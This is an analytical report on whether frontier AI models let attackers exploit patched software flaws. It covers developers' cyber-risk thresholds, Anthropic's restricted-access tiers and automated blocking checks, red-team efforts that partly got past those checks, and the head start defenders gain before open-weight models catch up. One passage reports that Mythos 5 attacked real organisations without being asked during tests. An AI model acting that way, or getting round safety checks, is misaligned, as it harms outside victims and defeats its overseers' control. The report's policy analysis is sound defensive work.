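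Moody's also names the high cost of computing, and expects both limits to be temporary. Cost seems a weaker explanation, at least for single exploits. A Windows exploit at about $2,000 would be a small expense for the same criminal, who sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data. Attackers who steal customers' keys don't pay for the model. But running hundreds of agents for weeks would cost far more, and heavy use of a stolen key is more likely to alert its owner.

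Safeguards have not kept attackers away from ordinary models, since all 832 accounts in Anthropic's study had managed some misuse before the company banned them. Safeguards may still have blocked the most useful requests or pushed some attackers towards models with fewer restrictions. The attacker in Unit 42's case made only limited use of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but Unit 42 does not mention safeguards as the reason and thinks the attacker was comparing products.

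Many attackers may also have little need for new exploits while their current methods work, as Root Evidence argues. That need would grow if more organisations required a second login step but still patched slowly.

Poor detection makes all these explanations uncertain. A victim's records may show that an exploit arrived, but rarely how the attacker wrote it. Confirmed break-ins also usually surface weeks or months afterwards, once investigators have finished, says Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*. The lack of a clear case by late October is therefore weak evidence about what attackers did in the summer and autumn of 2026. The most convincing proof would be a recovered log in which an attacker gives a model a new patch and gets back an exploit that the attacker then uses.

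## What do risk assessments conclude about models without safeguards?

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra at the highest level of its cyber capability scale. Anthropic has no formal rating for cyber risk, but it withheld Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at attacking computers. Assessors broadly agree that such models would help attackers a good deal without safeguards, but they disagree about how much harm would follow. Most developers' criteria focus on new flaws or well-protected targets, so they are poorly suited to assessing attacks on unpatched, weakly defended systems.

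### From capability to risk

To estimate risk from a test result, an assessor has to know what the model can do, who would use it, how many targets are vulnerable, and how much damage a successful attack would do.

Risk assessors in other fields identify a hazard, estimate how often it will occur, and estimate the consequences. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that tests of an AI model identify a hazard but provide little evidence about how often attackers will use the model and none about the consequences. A high score makes it more likely that attackers will find a model useful, but they may still ignore it if a lack of the skill it offers wasn't what limited them.

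Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing as a cautionary example. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had been available since November 2022 and language models can write fluent scam emails for almost nothing. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a sudden drop after March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain registration service. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck, but acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools.

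Risk assessments predict that attackers will adopt an AI tool if it cuts costs, lets them attack many more victims at once, requires little skill, or helps them get past defences. The amount of harm depends on who the attackers are and whether the tool makes new kinds of attack possible or enables attacks by people who could not carry them out before.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 innocently phrased questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot during an attack. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered at least 90 per cent of them and got between 33 and 55 per cent right. The researchers rated the risk as moderate because the answers mainly helped people who already had some skill do familiar things faster.

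The models in that exercise are long out of date, but the checklist is still useful. Using AI to build exploits from patches rates as riskier on it than chatbot advice did. It lowers costs, to about $2,000 per Windows exploit, but does little to help attackers avoid detection. It also doesn't create a new kind of attack, because criminals exploited patched flaws long before AI, and it probably helps existing criminals more than beginners. On balance, the checklist suggests that the risk is above moderate but doesn't show how far above.

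Lukošiūtė and Swanda also say they would be more worried by developments such as an open-weight model without safety training that gave much better answers, or automation of what attackers do after breaking in. Both are now closer to happening. In AISI's simulated company network, the open-weight GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, and its safeguards barely hindered it.

They discuss the objection that nobody can predict which abilities will become dangerous, so researchers should test widely and treat the results as early warnings. They reply that researchers have limited time and must choose what to test. Later evidence has largely supported the objection. In early 2025 the best agents in CVE-Bench exploited about one flaw in eight, and a researcher who dropped such tests because attackers weren't using the ability would have missed how quickly it improved.

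### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, defines two levels of cyber capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry body of leading AI developers, reprints both definitions.

A model counts as High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

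A model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real world critical systems". It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

N-day attacks on unhardened targets best fit the definition of High. The fit is imperfect because an attacker who starts from a patch has little to discover, and an unhardened target is not "reasonably hardened". But the definition covers removing bottlenecks in general, and Xiao and colleagues consider building exploits to have been the main bottleneck, so a model that produces working exploits from patches would seem to qualify.

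Such attacks could not make a model Critical, however many of them it made possible. For example, a model that could break into every unpatched hospital in a country, but into no well-protected system, would not meet either part of the definition, even though the attacks could harm patients.

This gap matters less for the strongest models. A model rated Critical can find and exploit new flaws in hardened systems, so it can almost certainly exploit published flaws in weaker ones. But models gain the easier ability first, so a developer that reserved its strictest measures for Critical models could have a model that is very good at exploiting published flaws well before those measures applied.

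In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability as a precaution, the first time it had treated a model this way. GPT-5.6 Sol was also classified as High. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability for Astra, then unreleased. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert judgement, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

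OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the rating when Astra was released on 3 September. According to OpenAI, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person ..." if it has the right tools and access.

The public evidence falls somewhat short of the definition. OpenAI has described only two hardened targets, and experts directed Astra at both, so the results don't obviously cover "many" systems or show that Astra worked "without human intervention". OpenAI may have had other results, or it may have chosen to be cautious. Either way, the rating is good evidence that Astra without safeguards would be dangerous to unpatched systems, which are much easier targets than the ones OpenAI used.

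The rating describes what Astra can do, not OpenAI's view of the risk from the version it sells. OpenAI says it significantly strengthened that version's protections against harmful cyber use.

### Google DeepMind and the other developers

Under Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, a model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The definition doesn't require a zero-day or a hardened target, and the combined expected harm from thousands of N-day attacks might well be severe. But "high-impact" could also mean that each attack has to be serious by itself, which would exclude most attacks on small firms.

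The table compares the thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum lists, as they stood in January 2026. The last column is an interpretation of the wording, not something the companies have stated.

| Developer and level | What the model must be able to do | Would N-day attacks on unhardened targets count? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person discover new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation | No, because the flaws must be new |
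| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Only if the attacks were sophisticated and destructive |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Possibly, depending on how one adds up the harm |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Take over a company network that follows best practice, such as full patching | No |
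| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and exploit critical zero-days in well-secured software before defenders can patch them | No |
| Microsoft, High | Help people of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Yes, if they were disruptive enough |
| Microsoft, Critical | Help a low-skilled person find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or help experts attack hardened targets in new ways | Yes, under the first part |
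| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to attacks on a large scale | Probably |
| OpenAI, Critical | Exploit zero-days in many hardened systems, or attack hardened targets in new ways | No |

Microsoft is the clearest exception to the focus on hardened targets. By its wording, a model would already be Critical if it let beginners exploit major published flaws. OpenAI would probably call the same model High, so the two companies' labels are not interchangeable.

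Meta has a third threshold, for "widespread economic damage" through large-scale fraud and scams. A single scam is rarely a catastrophe, so Meta evidently accepts that small harms can add up. It has no equivalent threshold for break-ins through unpatched flaws.

The Forum found that developers' thresholds had converged on two dangers: models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out a whole attack by themselves. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major step up from exploiting known weaknesses. This makes some sense, because a system's owner can patch a known flaw but not an unknown one. The argument is much weaker for a hospital that can't patch its scanner until the manufacturer allows it.

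The Frontier Model Forum says its members have not agreed on what "significant" help means, or on what "best practice" a target must follow to count as well protected. They have also not decided how to treat cumulative help, where many novices together put defenders at a disadvantage although none of them achieves a large attack alone. N-day attacks on small organisations are a good example of this problem.

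The report also notes that developers' frameworks generally leave out highly skilled groups, such as those working for governments, even though these groups could do the most damage. The omission may not matter much for patched flaws, since these groups could already build exploits without AI. AI would still make them faster and could let them attack more targets with the same staff.

### Why Anthropic has no formal rating for cyber

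Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. The October 2024 version said that cyber capabilities "require significant investigation", according to the analysis *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. The Forum's list includes this among the thresholds, but it is a weaker commitment than a threshold that triggers particular safeguards.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the first of the regular reports the company publishes under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which replaced its earlier rules on 24 February. The report rates four risks as low or very low: sabotage by AI models, automated research, known types of chemical and biological weapons, and new types of such weapons. The four do not include cyberattacks by people who misuse a model.

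Anthropic argues that focusing on a few risks produces better safeguards than spreading its effort over many. It uses "catastrophic" to mean the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A ransomware outbreak would have to be extraordinarily damaging to meet that description.

Anthropic's criteria for choosing risks are less clear-cut for cyber. One is expected damage, the sum of each harm's probability times its size, and many small attacks could score highly on that. Another is that AI must have a clear role beyond existing technology, which counts against N-days because attackers already exploit them without AI. Anthropic also gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. Being able to develop exploits in hours instead of weeks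 might be such a reason.

The company gives more weight to threats that come with little warning, because prevention is the only good option against them. Cyberattacks happen all the time, so a rise in attacks should be noticeable before it becomes a disaster. But detection of AI-assisted attacks is poor, which makes the prospect of early warning less reassuring.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on Anthropic's 186-page report, points out that the report has no chapter, rating or threshold for cyber, yet cyber accounts for more of its changes than anything else. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model itself acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". The main reason was AISI's July tests, in which Mythos 5 acted against real organisations with its normal safeguards off. Anthropic thought its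 own arguments probably still supported "very low".

When Mythos 5 attacked outsiders without anyone asking it to, the incident counted towards a formal rating, but the same attack would have come under none of the report's categories if a criminal had asked for it.

Elsewhere in the August report, Anthropic treats cyberattacks as a major danger. It worries about competitors who train models on Claude's output, and one of its tests for whether they have succeeded is improvement on tasks it considers high-risk. According to the commentary, those tasks are coding, biology and attacks on computers.

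### The decision to hold back Mythos Preview

Cyber capabilities also led Anthropic to its most drastic release decision, which was to restrict Mythos Preview. *Overview*, a third-party summary of the model's safety report, attributes the restriction to these capabilities and not to a requirement of the scaling policy. Mythos Preview had solved every task in Cybench, a common set of hacking exercises, and had far outperformed Opus 4.6 in the Firefox 147 test.

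Anthropic limited the model to Project Glasswing's partners. It had also warned US officials that the model made cyberattacks significantly more likely, according to Axios reporting cited by Fortune (2026). In June the company formalised this split between restricted and general access with its next model, whose safety report describes two versions. Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk cybersecurity work, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

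Anthropic evidently thinks a model of this kind is too dangerous to sell to everyone without safeguards, whatever its formal list includes. Anthropic based this judgement on all of the model's abilities, and it doesn't show how much weight Anthropic gave to the exploitation of patched flaws.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi calls it "odd, even now" to leave cyber out of the main threat models. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice. He also worries that a company that picks a few example threats will come to treat them as the only ones that matter.

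He expects AI companies to act on an obvious danger even when it falls outside their written thresholds, which is roughly what Anthropic did. But when Anthropic acts case by case, without a threshold, outsiders can't tell what would make it restrict another model or lift a restriction, and they have no rule to hold it to if commercial pressure grows. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complains more broadly in Fortune that AI is entering offensive cyber operations faster than policymakers can build rules for it.

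Anthropic's reports distinguish the risk that its own models add on top of everyone else's from the risk that would exist if every developer had similar models and practices. This distinction would be useful for cyber. If attackers already had three good exploit-building models without safeguards, a fourth would add very little risk, but the total risk could still be high.

### What public bodies have concluded

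AISI has come closest to testing the question directly. Its April conclusion about Mythos Preview applies to small, weakly defended companies, which developers' thresholds tend to leave out. Testers usually see more of a model's ability than customers do. Anthropic, for example, gives cyber evaluators models with reduced safeguards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

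In the same month, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) warned organisations in its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the newest models can "reportedly" cut the time for finding flaws and building exploits from months to hours. The agency had seen no sign of misuse. It was passing on others' findings, as "reportedly" suggests, and published the advisory almost two months before Anthropic's N-day study.

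The agency's advice still suits N-days well. It tells organisations to first fix every critical and high-severity flaw on internet-facing systems, then require a second login step for administrators, or restrict which addresses can connect to systems that can't support one. It also advises locking down test systems or disconnecting them from the internet. A second login step would probably have stopped the FortiGate attacker but not the Citrix Bleed intruders, which is presumably why the agency put patching first.

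Britain's NCSC has become more worried over time. In 2024 it judged that using AI in attacks took moderate technical expertise, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda report. Its "patch wave" warning of May 2026 was more urgent but still concerned skilled people with AI. The NCSC seems to have changed its view more about how much a capable attacker can do than about beginners.

These bodies mostly advise organisations on how to protect themselves. That advice is sound whether AI makes attacks twice or twenty times as common, so it doesn't establish how severe the harm would be.

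### Could many small attacks amount to a catastrophe?

A computer break-in at a dental practice or a small water company harms its owner and customers but is not a catastrophe. Those who worry about severe harm point out that a model can attack thousands of them, and that unpatched systems are most common in organizations short of staff and money.

Attacks through a shared flaw also tend to happen close together, and a hundred break-ins in one week could do more harm than a hundred spread over a year. When one hospital loses its computers, ambulances can take patients to the next, but that hospital may also be down if it runs the same unpatched software. The firms that help victims recover can also handle only a limited number of cases at once.

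Past attacks give this view some support. WannaCry showed that exploiting one patched flaw can disrupt many hospitals at once. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that developers study "catastrophic cyberattacks like NotPetya" when they imagine the worst cases. NotPetya spread around the world in June 2017. It moved between machines partly through an N-day, the same Windows flaw that WannaCry used, which Microsoft had fixed more than three months earlier.

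Others think the harm would stay limited. Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* reports that experts think key factors currently limit the risk of catastrophe from AI-enabled attacks, "as far as we know". The article responded to Anthropic's August 2025 account of criminals using Claude for extortion, so it predates Mythos Preview. Most ransomware victims eventually restore their systems; the NHS, for example, rebooked its appointments and continued operating. Criminals who want a ransom also have reason to leave the victim able to pay, and a visible wave of attacks would push other organisations to patch.

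The FortiGate campaign fits this more relaxed view, because although it had many victims, the harm AWS described was mostly stolen login details. However, the attacker might have done more with a stronger model.

Part of this dispute is about definitions. Someone who reserves "catastrophe" for threats to civilisation can still believe that N-day attacks might cause billions of dollars in damage and some deaths. "Recoverable" is also ambiguous. A company can restore its files from a backup, but nobody can undo a leak of medical records, and a patient whose treatment came too late may not recover.

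The main disagreement is over whether attacks would come in waves or one at a time, and whether anything besides exploits limits how many victims criminals can handle. If attacks come one at a time and criminals already have as many victims as they can handle, the sceptics are probably right. Cheap exploits for patched flaws look most dangerous in a self-spreading attack like WannaCry, because it needs no staff for each victim.

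### Estimates in dollars

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) offers a way to put numbers on this. For a given type of attack, the expected loss per year is roughly:

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Experts first estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimate how each would change if attackers had a model with certain test scores. A computer simulation draws many random values from the experts' ranges and combines them to produce a spread of possible losses.

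A made-up example shows how the parts interact. Suppose 200 criminal groups each attack 50 small organisations a year, 4 per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $250,000. That makes 400 successes and a total loss of $100 million. Now suppose AI raises the number of groups to 300, the attacks per group to 100, and the success rate to 10 per cent. That makes 3,000 successes and a total loss of $750 million. The loss is 7.5 times as large because the three increases, of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times, multiply together.

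Suppose instead that each group has only enough people to extort two victims a year, the same number as before. Better exploits then don't help the existing groups extort more victims. The 100 new groups raise the total by only half, to 600 victims and $150 million. The model's ability is the same in both cases, so a capability test would give the same result.

The errors also multiply, so if each of the four quantities could be wrong by a factor of two, the answer could be wrong by a factor of 16.

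*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this kind of estimate to several attack scenarios. In its estimates, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected annual loss in nearly all of the scenarios, and AI able to get top scores on the tests raised it further. The models of 2026 may be closer to the second case, since Mythos Preview got a perfect score on Cybench.

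The estimated risk fell in two scenarios when attackers had the AI of late 2025: espionage by the most capable class of attacker, and ransomware against large enterprises. It is hard to see why access to AI would make attackers less dangerous, since they could always choose not to use it. The experts may have expected some attackers to rely on it unwisely, but the falls could also just reflect how uncertain such estimates are.

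Some of the estimates came from language models simulating experts. The reasons they generated for the higher risk included personalised emails and research on targets. This reasoning is questionable, because the phishing figures suggest that attackers were not limited by their ability to write emails. The study also found no clear link between an attacker's skill and how much AI increased the risk, which gives little support to the common assumption that beginners gain most.

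These estimates come closer to measuring risk than the capability tests do, but they predate Mythos Preview and are not specific to unpatched systems. The table compares the main assessments. For OpenAI's ratings, "capability only" means that the level depends on what the model can do, not on the released version's safeguards.

| Assessment | Protections off | Targets | Steps covered | Conclusion |
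|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI on Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Probably some, as is usual for Anthropic's cyber evaluators | Undefended simulated company network | Capability | Can attack small, weakly defended companies once it has network access |
| Xiao and colleagues on Claude models, June 2026 | Safeguards on the public models | Unpatched Firefox engine and Windows, with built-in protections on | Capability, cost and time that targets stay open | Someone without training could exploit a month's patches in an afternoon (an overstatement) |
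| OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol | Capability only | Levels refer to reasonably hardened and hardened targets | Capability | High |
| OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Capability only | Many well-protected systems | Capability | Critical |
| Anthropic on Mythos Preview, as summarised in *Overview* | Not given in the summary | Firefox, hacking exercises and a private cyber range | Capability | Unsuitable for general release |
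| Anthropic's August 2026 report, according to the commentary | No separate cyber assessment | None | None for misuse by attackers | No cyber rating |
| Lukošiūtė and Swanda on three older chatbots | None | None, only technical questions | Capability, users and harm | Moderate risk |
| *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* | None, as it relies on estimates | Victims in several attack scenarios | Users, chance of success and harm | AI of late 2025 raises expected losses in nearly all scenarios |
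| CSA Singapore, April 2026 | None, as it relies on others' findings | Organisations in general, internet-facing systems first | Capability and open targets | Faster exploitation is possible, with no sign of misuse yet |

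## How much time do safeguards and restricted access buy?

Anthropic let selected defenders use Mythos Preview 63 days before it released a related model, Fable 5, to the public. That is little time to find and fix flaws and get the fixes installed, since installation alone takes organisations a median of 43 to 107 days. But Fable 5 came with safeguards, so its release did not give attackers the same abilities. The defenders' head start ends when attackers get a similar model without safeguards, most likely an open-weight one. In July 2026 AISI estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

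### What Claude Opus 5 blocks and allows

Safeguards matter more as the public models improve. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July. With safeguards off, it built working exploits in 131 of 250 attempts on flaws in Firefox 147, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Opus 4.8 had succeeded in 22 attempts and Mythos 5 in 221.

For ordinary customers, Anthropic adds two automatic checks. A probe that reads the model's internal activity screens every conversation. If the probe flags a conversation, a second language model examines it, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks it.

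With these checks on, customers can still ask Opus 5 to find flaws in source code and to fix known flaws. Anthropic designed the checks to block searches for flaws in compiled programs, penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and exploit building. Anthropic says it blocks exploit building because people can sometimes make an exploit from a public report of a flaw or from its patch, a concern that applies directly to N-days. Opus 5 should therefore help a company write or install a patch, but should not help anyone use another developer's patch to build an attack.

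The rule about source code is a rough way to tell defenders from attackers. A company checking its own product has the source code, while an outsider attacking commercial software usually has only the compiled program. But anyone, including an attacker, can read the source code of Firefox or Linux. And a hospital examining the software in a scanner it bought will usually have only the compiled version, so the checks would block it.

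No rule based on the task alone could separate attackers from defenders, because they often do the same work. A security team that can't install a thousand fixes at once may want an exploit to learn which flaws would give an intruder control of its machines. In Anthropic's view, the difference is who is doing the work and with whose permission. Anthropic can rarely confirm either from a conversation with a chatbot, so it verifies some users and relaxes its safeguards for them.

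### How well the blocks hold

Anthropic tested its checks on a later model, Opus 5.5, using ten multi-stage attack exercises with five attempts at each. The table combines the results, as given in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), with the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

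| Access | Main work allowed | Who can apply | Target for a decision | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Reviewing source code, fixing known flaws | No application | None | 0 of 50 |
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, building exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer | 34 of 50 |
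| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | None set | 67.6% with no safeguards |

In tests without special access, the checks stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. This shows that they detect an undisguised attack attempt, but a real attacker would try to get past them.

Outside testers who tried to get past the safeguards have mostly failed. One firm spent roughly 100 hours on Opus 5's safeguards and completed one forbidden task, and two others completed none. Anthropic (2026) reports in its safety report that AISI got further with Fable 5 in June. Within a few hours, AISI's testers got answers to single questions about attacking systems. After about two more days, they sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long one. In the same report, Anthropic says it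 expects the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

Several days is much shorter than the weeks that patching takes. But a developer can repair its safeguards much faster than a hospital can patch a scanner. It can also ban the attacker's account. Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had a new check ready by the end of the month and that the check blocks the method in over 99 per cent of cases.

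### The cost to legitimate users

Anthropic acknowledges that the new check also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company had already set Fable 5's checks to block many requests that were probably harmless, to miss fewer harmful ones. It calls this the "safety margin", and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers the blocked requests.

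Opus 5 blocks far less defensive coding than Fable 5 while catching nearly as many harmful requests. Anthropic made these measurements itself and used a language model to decide which conversations were defensive.

Anthropic blocks verified users less, but verification takes effort. An organisation that wants Red Team Access must confirm that it runs background checks, controls the devices its staff use and has phishing-resistant logins. It can give access to at most 75 people. A small testing firm without a recognised credential must have been in business for at least a year and employ two certified testers. Independent researchers can't apply for this tier. Anthropic warns that its checks may still block some work that a user's tier allows.

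Among legitimate users, safeguards and restricted access mainly hinder those who test defences. They affect an organisation that is behind on its updates much less, because installing a patch requires none of the blocked abilities.

### From 50 organisations to three tiers

Anthropic has widened access to its strongest models in stages since it announced Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave Mythos Preview to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to other organisations that maintain critical software:

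| Date in 2026 | Days since 7 April | New access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Mythos Preview for roughly 50 organisations |
| 2 June | 56 | Mythos Preview for about 150 more, including some in power, water and healthcare |
| 9 June | 63 | Mythos 5 for a few vetted partners, and Fable 5 for the public |
| 24 July | 108 | Opus 5 for the public |
| 21 August | 136 | Mythos 5 through security tools that return only patches or findings |
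| 6 October | 182 | Mythos 5.1 for those who pass verification, in three tiers |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. When Fable 5's checks flag a request, Opus 4.8 handles it instead, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 did. Fable 5's release on day 63 therefore ended the head start only against attackers who could get past the checks.

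The US government was less confident. After learning of Amazon's finding, it applied export controls to both models on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, including vetted defenders, who lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The August change lets Mythos 5 help defenders with less risk of also helping attackers. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), customers can have the model scan their code and suggest patches, but they can't give it instructions directly, so they can't ask it for an exploit.

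OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, which gives defenders a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Next Web reported that neither that model nor Mythos Preview was available to the public in May. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how OpenAI vets researchers and organisations to decide who gets its less restricted models.

By late July, restricted access was keeping less attack capability from the public than it had in April. AISI found that an early version of Opus 5 was about as good at attacking networks as the Mythos models. It completed the attack on AISI's undefended company network in 8 of 10 attempts, and came within one step of completing the attack on a newer test network with basic protections such as antivirus software. Anyone can buy Opus 5, so its safeguards are now the main thing keeping ordinary customers from using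 this ability.

### Sixty-three days and a 107-day patch

A head start helps an organisation only with flaws it patches before the head start ends. For each of three patching speeds, the table gives the latest day, counted from 7 April, on which a software maker could release a fix in time for organisations to install it. The second and third rows assume that an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview after AISI's estimated lag.

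| What ends the head start | Length | 43 days to patch | 87 days to patch | 107 days to patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's release on 9 June | 63 days | Day 20 | Too late from the start | Too late from the start |
| Open-weight model after four months (7 August) | 122 days | Day 79 | Day 35 | Day 15 |
| Open-weight model after seven months (7 November) | 214 days | Day 171 | Day 127 | Day 107 |

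The last column is probably the most relevant. Moody's figure of 107 days is for flaws with no known exploitation, which should include most of those Glasswing's partners found. Since these are medians, about half the cases would take longer.

Software makers also needed time to write the fixes. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in early June that maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws disclosed to them. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said the bottleneck was verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, now that models can find so many.

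By October the totals had reached about 135,000 flaws found and just over 9,300 patches, or roughly one patch for every 14 flaws, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. The true share of flaws fixed may be higher, because one patch can fix several flaws and the partners' figures came from only 33 organisations. But for most of the flaws found, there is no sign that users had a patch to install during the first 63 days.

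### Flaws disclosed after the head start

Suppose a hospital had installed every available fix by 9 June. Microsoft then fixed hundreds more flaws a month, and each fix started a new patch gap. An attacker who already has a capable model when a fix appears can start work that day, so the earlier head start gives the hospital no extra time to install it.

Fixes by Glasswing's partners also create N-days. Anthropic delays publishing details of the vulnerabilities so that users have time to update, but attackers can still learn much from the patches.

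The head start has a lasting benefit if it leaves fewer flaws in the software, or if organisations use the time to change how they patch. An organisation that cut its patching time from 43 days to ten would also be safer against later flaws. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic has urged defenders to test and deploy patches faster. Others doubt that defenders can adapt quickly enough. According to CyberScoop, the Cloud Security Alliance and two other security organisations said in a joint report that they expect AI-assisted attackers to overwhelm many organisations in the near term.

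### Why open-weight models matter most

A company that sells access to a model can block requests, ban accounts and repair its safeguards. None of this works once people have downloaded an open-weight model and removed its safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. The head start therefore depends heavily on how soon an open-weight model becomes good enough at exploiting patched vulnerabilities.

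AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the leading closed models. Neither model finished the attack on AISI's simulated company network.

The lag may be longer for building exploits. In ExploitGym, the slightly older GLM-5.1 did far worse than Mythos Preview. Anthropic also forecast a longer lag of six to twelve months, and repeated that forecast on 2 June. On that forecast, many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview between December 2026 and June 2027. Anthropic warned that they could release them without safeguards. AISI's lag, counted from April, suggests such models would arrive between August and November 2026. That lag is based on past models, though, and the next one could take longer to match.

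The newest evidence is single cases, such as the August break-in that Ezra and Zhang describe, and these don't measure the lag. The open-weight model in that case may have been far weaker than Mythos Preview and still good enough to exploit those particular flaws.

As closed models improve, open-weight models could stay seven months behind indefinitely and still become good enough to exploit unpatched systems, because an attacker doesn't need to match the newest closed model. An open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview was in April would be enough, and a weaker one might work against targets without the usual protections.

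### Does restricted access help defenders or hold them back?

Supporters of restricted access can point to the at least 129,000 verified flaws that Glasswing's partners found between April and July. Including Anthropic's own finds, testers have rated more than 33,000 flaws as high-severity or critical, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher, but it extrapolated this from a few partners. Over roughly the same months, Anthropic detected no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos and Fable models. This suggests that defenders made good use of the strongest models while attackers mostly went without them, although with so few patches, much of the benefit had yet to reach users.

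Critics can argue that the restrictions kept out far more defenders than they let in. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had access at that point, and others had spent two months lobbying for it, Axios reported. Attackers meanwhile had other models. The attacker who broke into 600 FortiGate firewalls used ordinary commercial AI services.

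The Amazon incident partly supports the critics. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests. Every model it tried could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. For those flaws, blocking Fable 5 would have inconvenienced defenders without stopping an attacker. But there were only a few of these flaws, and they were evidently not hard ones.

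Results on harder tasks support the restrictions. When Anthropic had models search open-source programs for new flaws, Opus 5 caused a crash or worse in 79.4 per cent of the targets and Mythos 5 in 80 per cent. Opus 5 reached the highest level of control in only four targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. A defender who can use Opus 5 but not Mythos 5 therefore loses little ability to find flaws in source code. The restrictions mainly withhold skill at exploiting flaws, which attackers need more than defenders do. Even the older Opus 4.8 was useful for defence. CyberScoop reports that customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

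The critics are most convincing about professional testers and independent researchers, who need to build exploits and had to wait months for access or still can't get it. Their case is weaker for a small company with unpatched servers, which is short of staff and testing time and would gain little from a model that builds exploits. A delay of several months before attackers get such a model is probably worth having for that company, but only if the company learns to patch faster in the meantime. The medians of 43 to 107 days come from data collected before Glasswing began, so they don't measure whether organisations have patched faster since.
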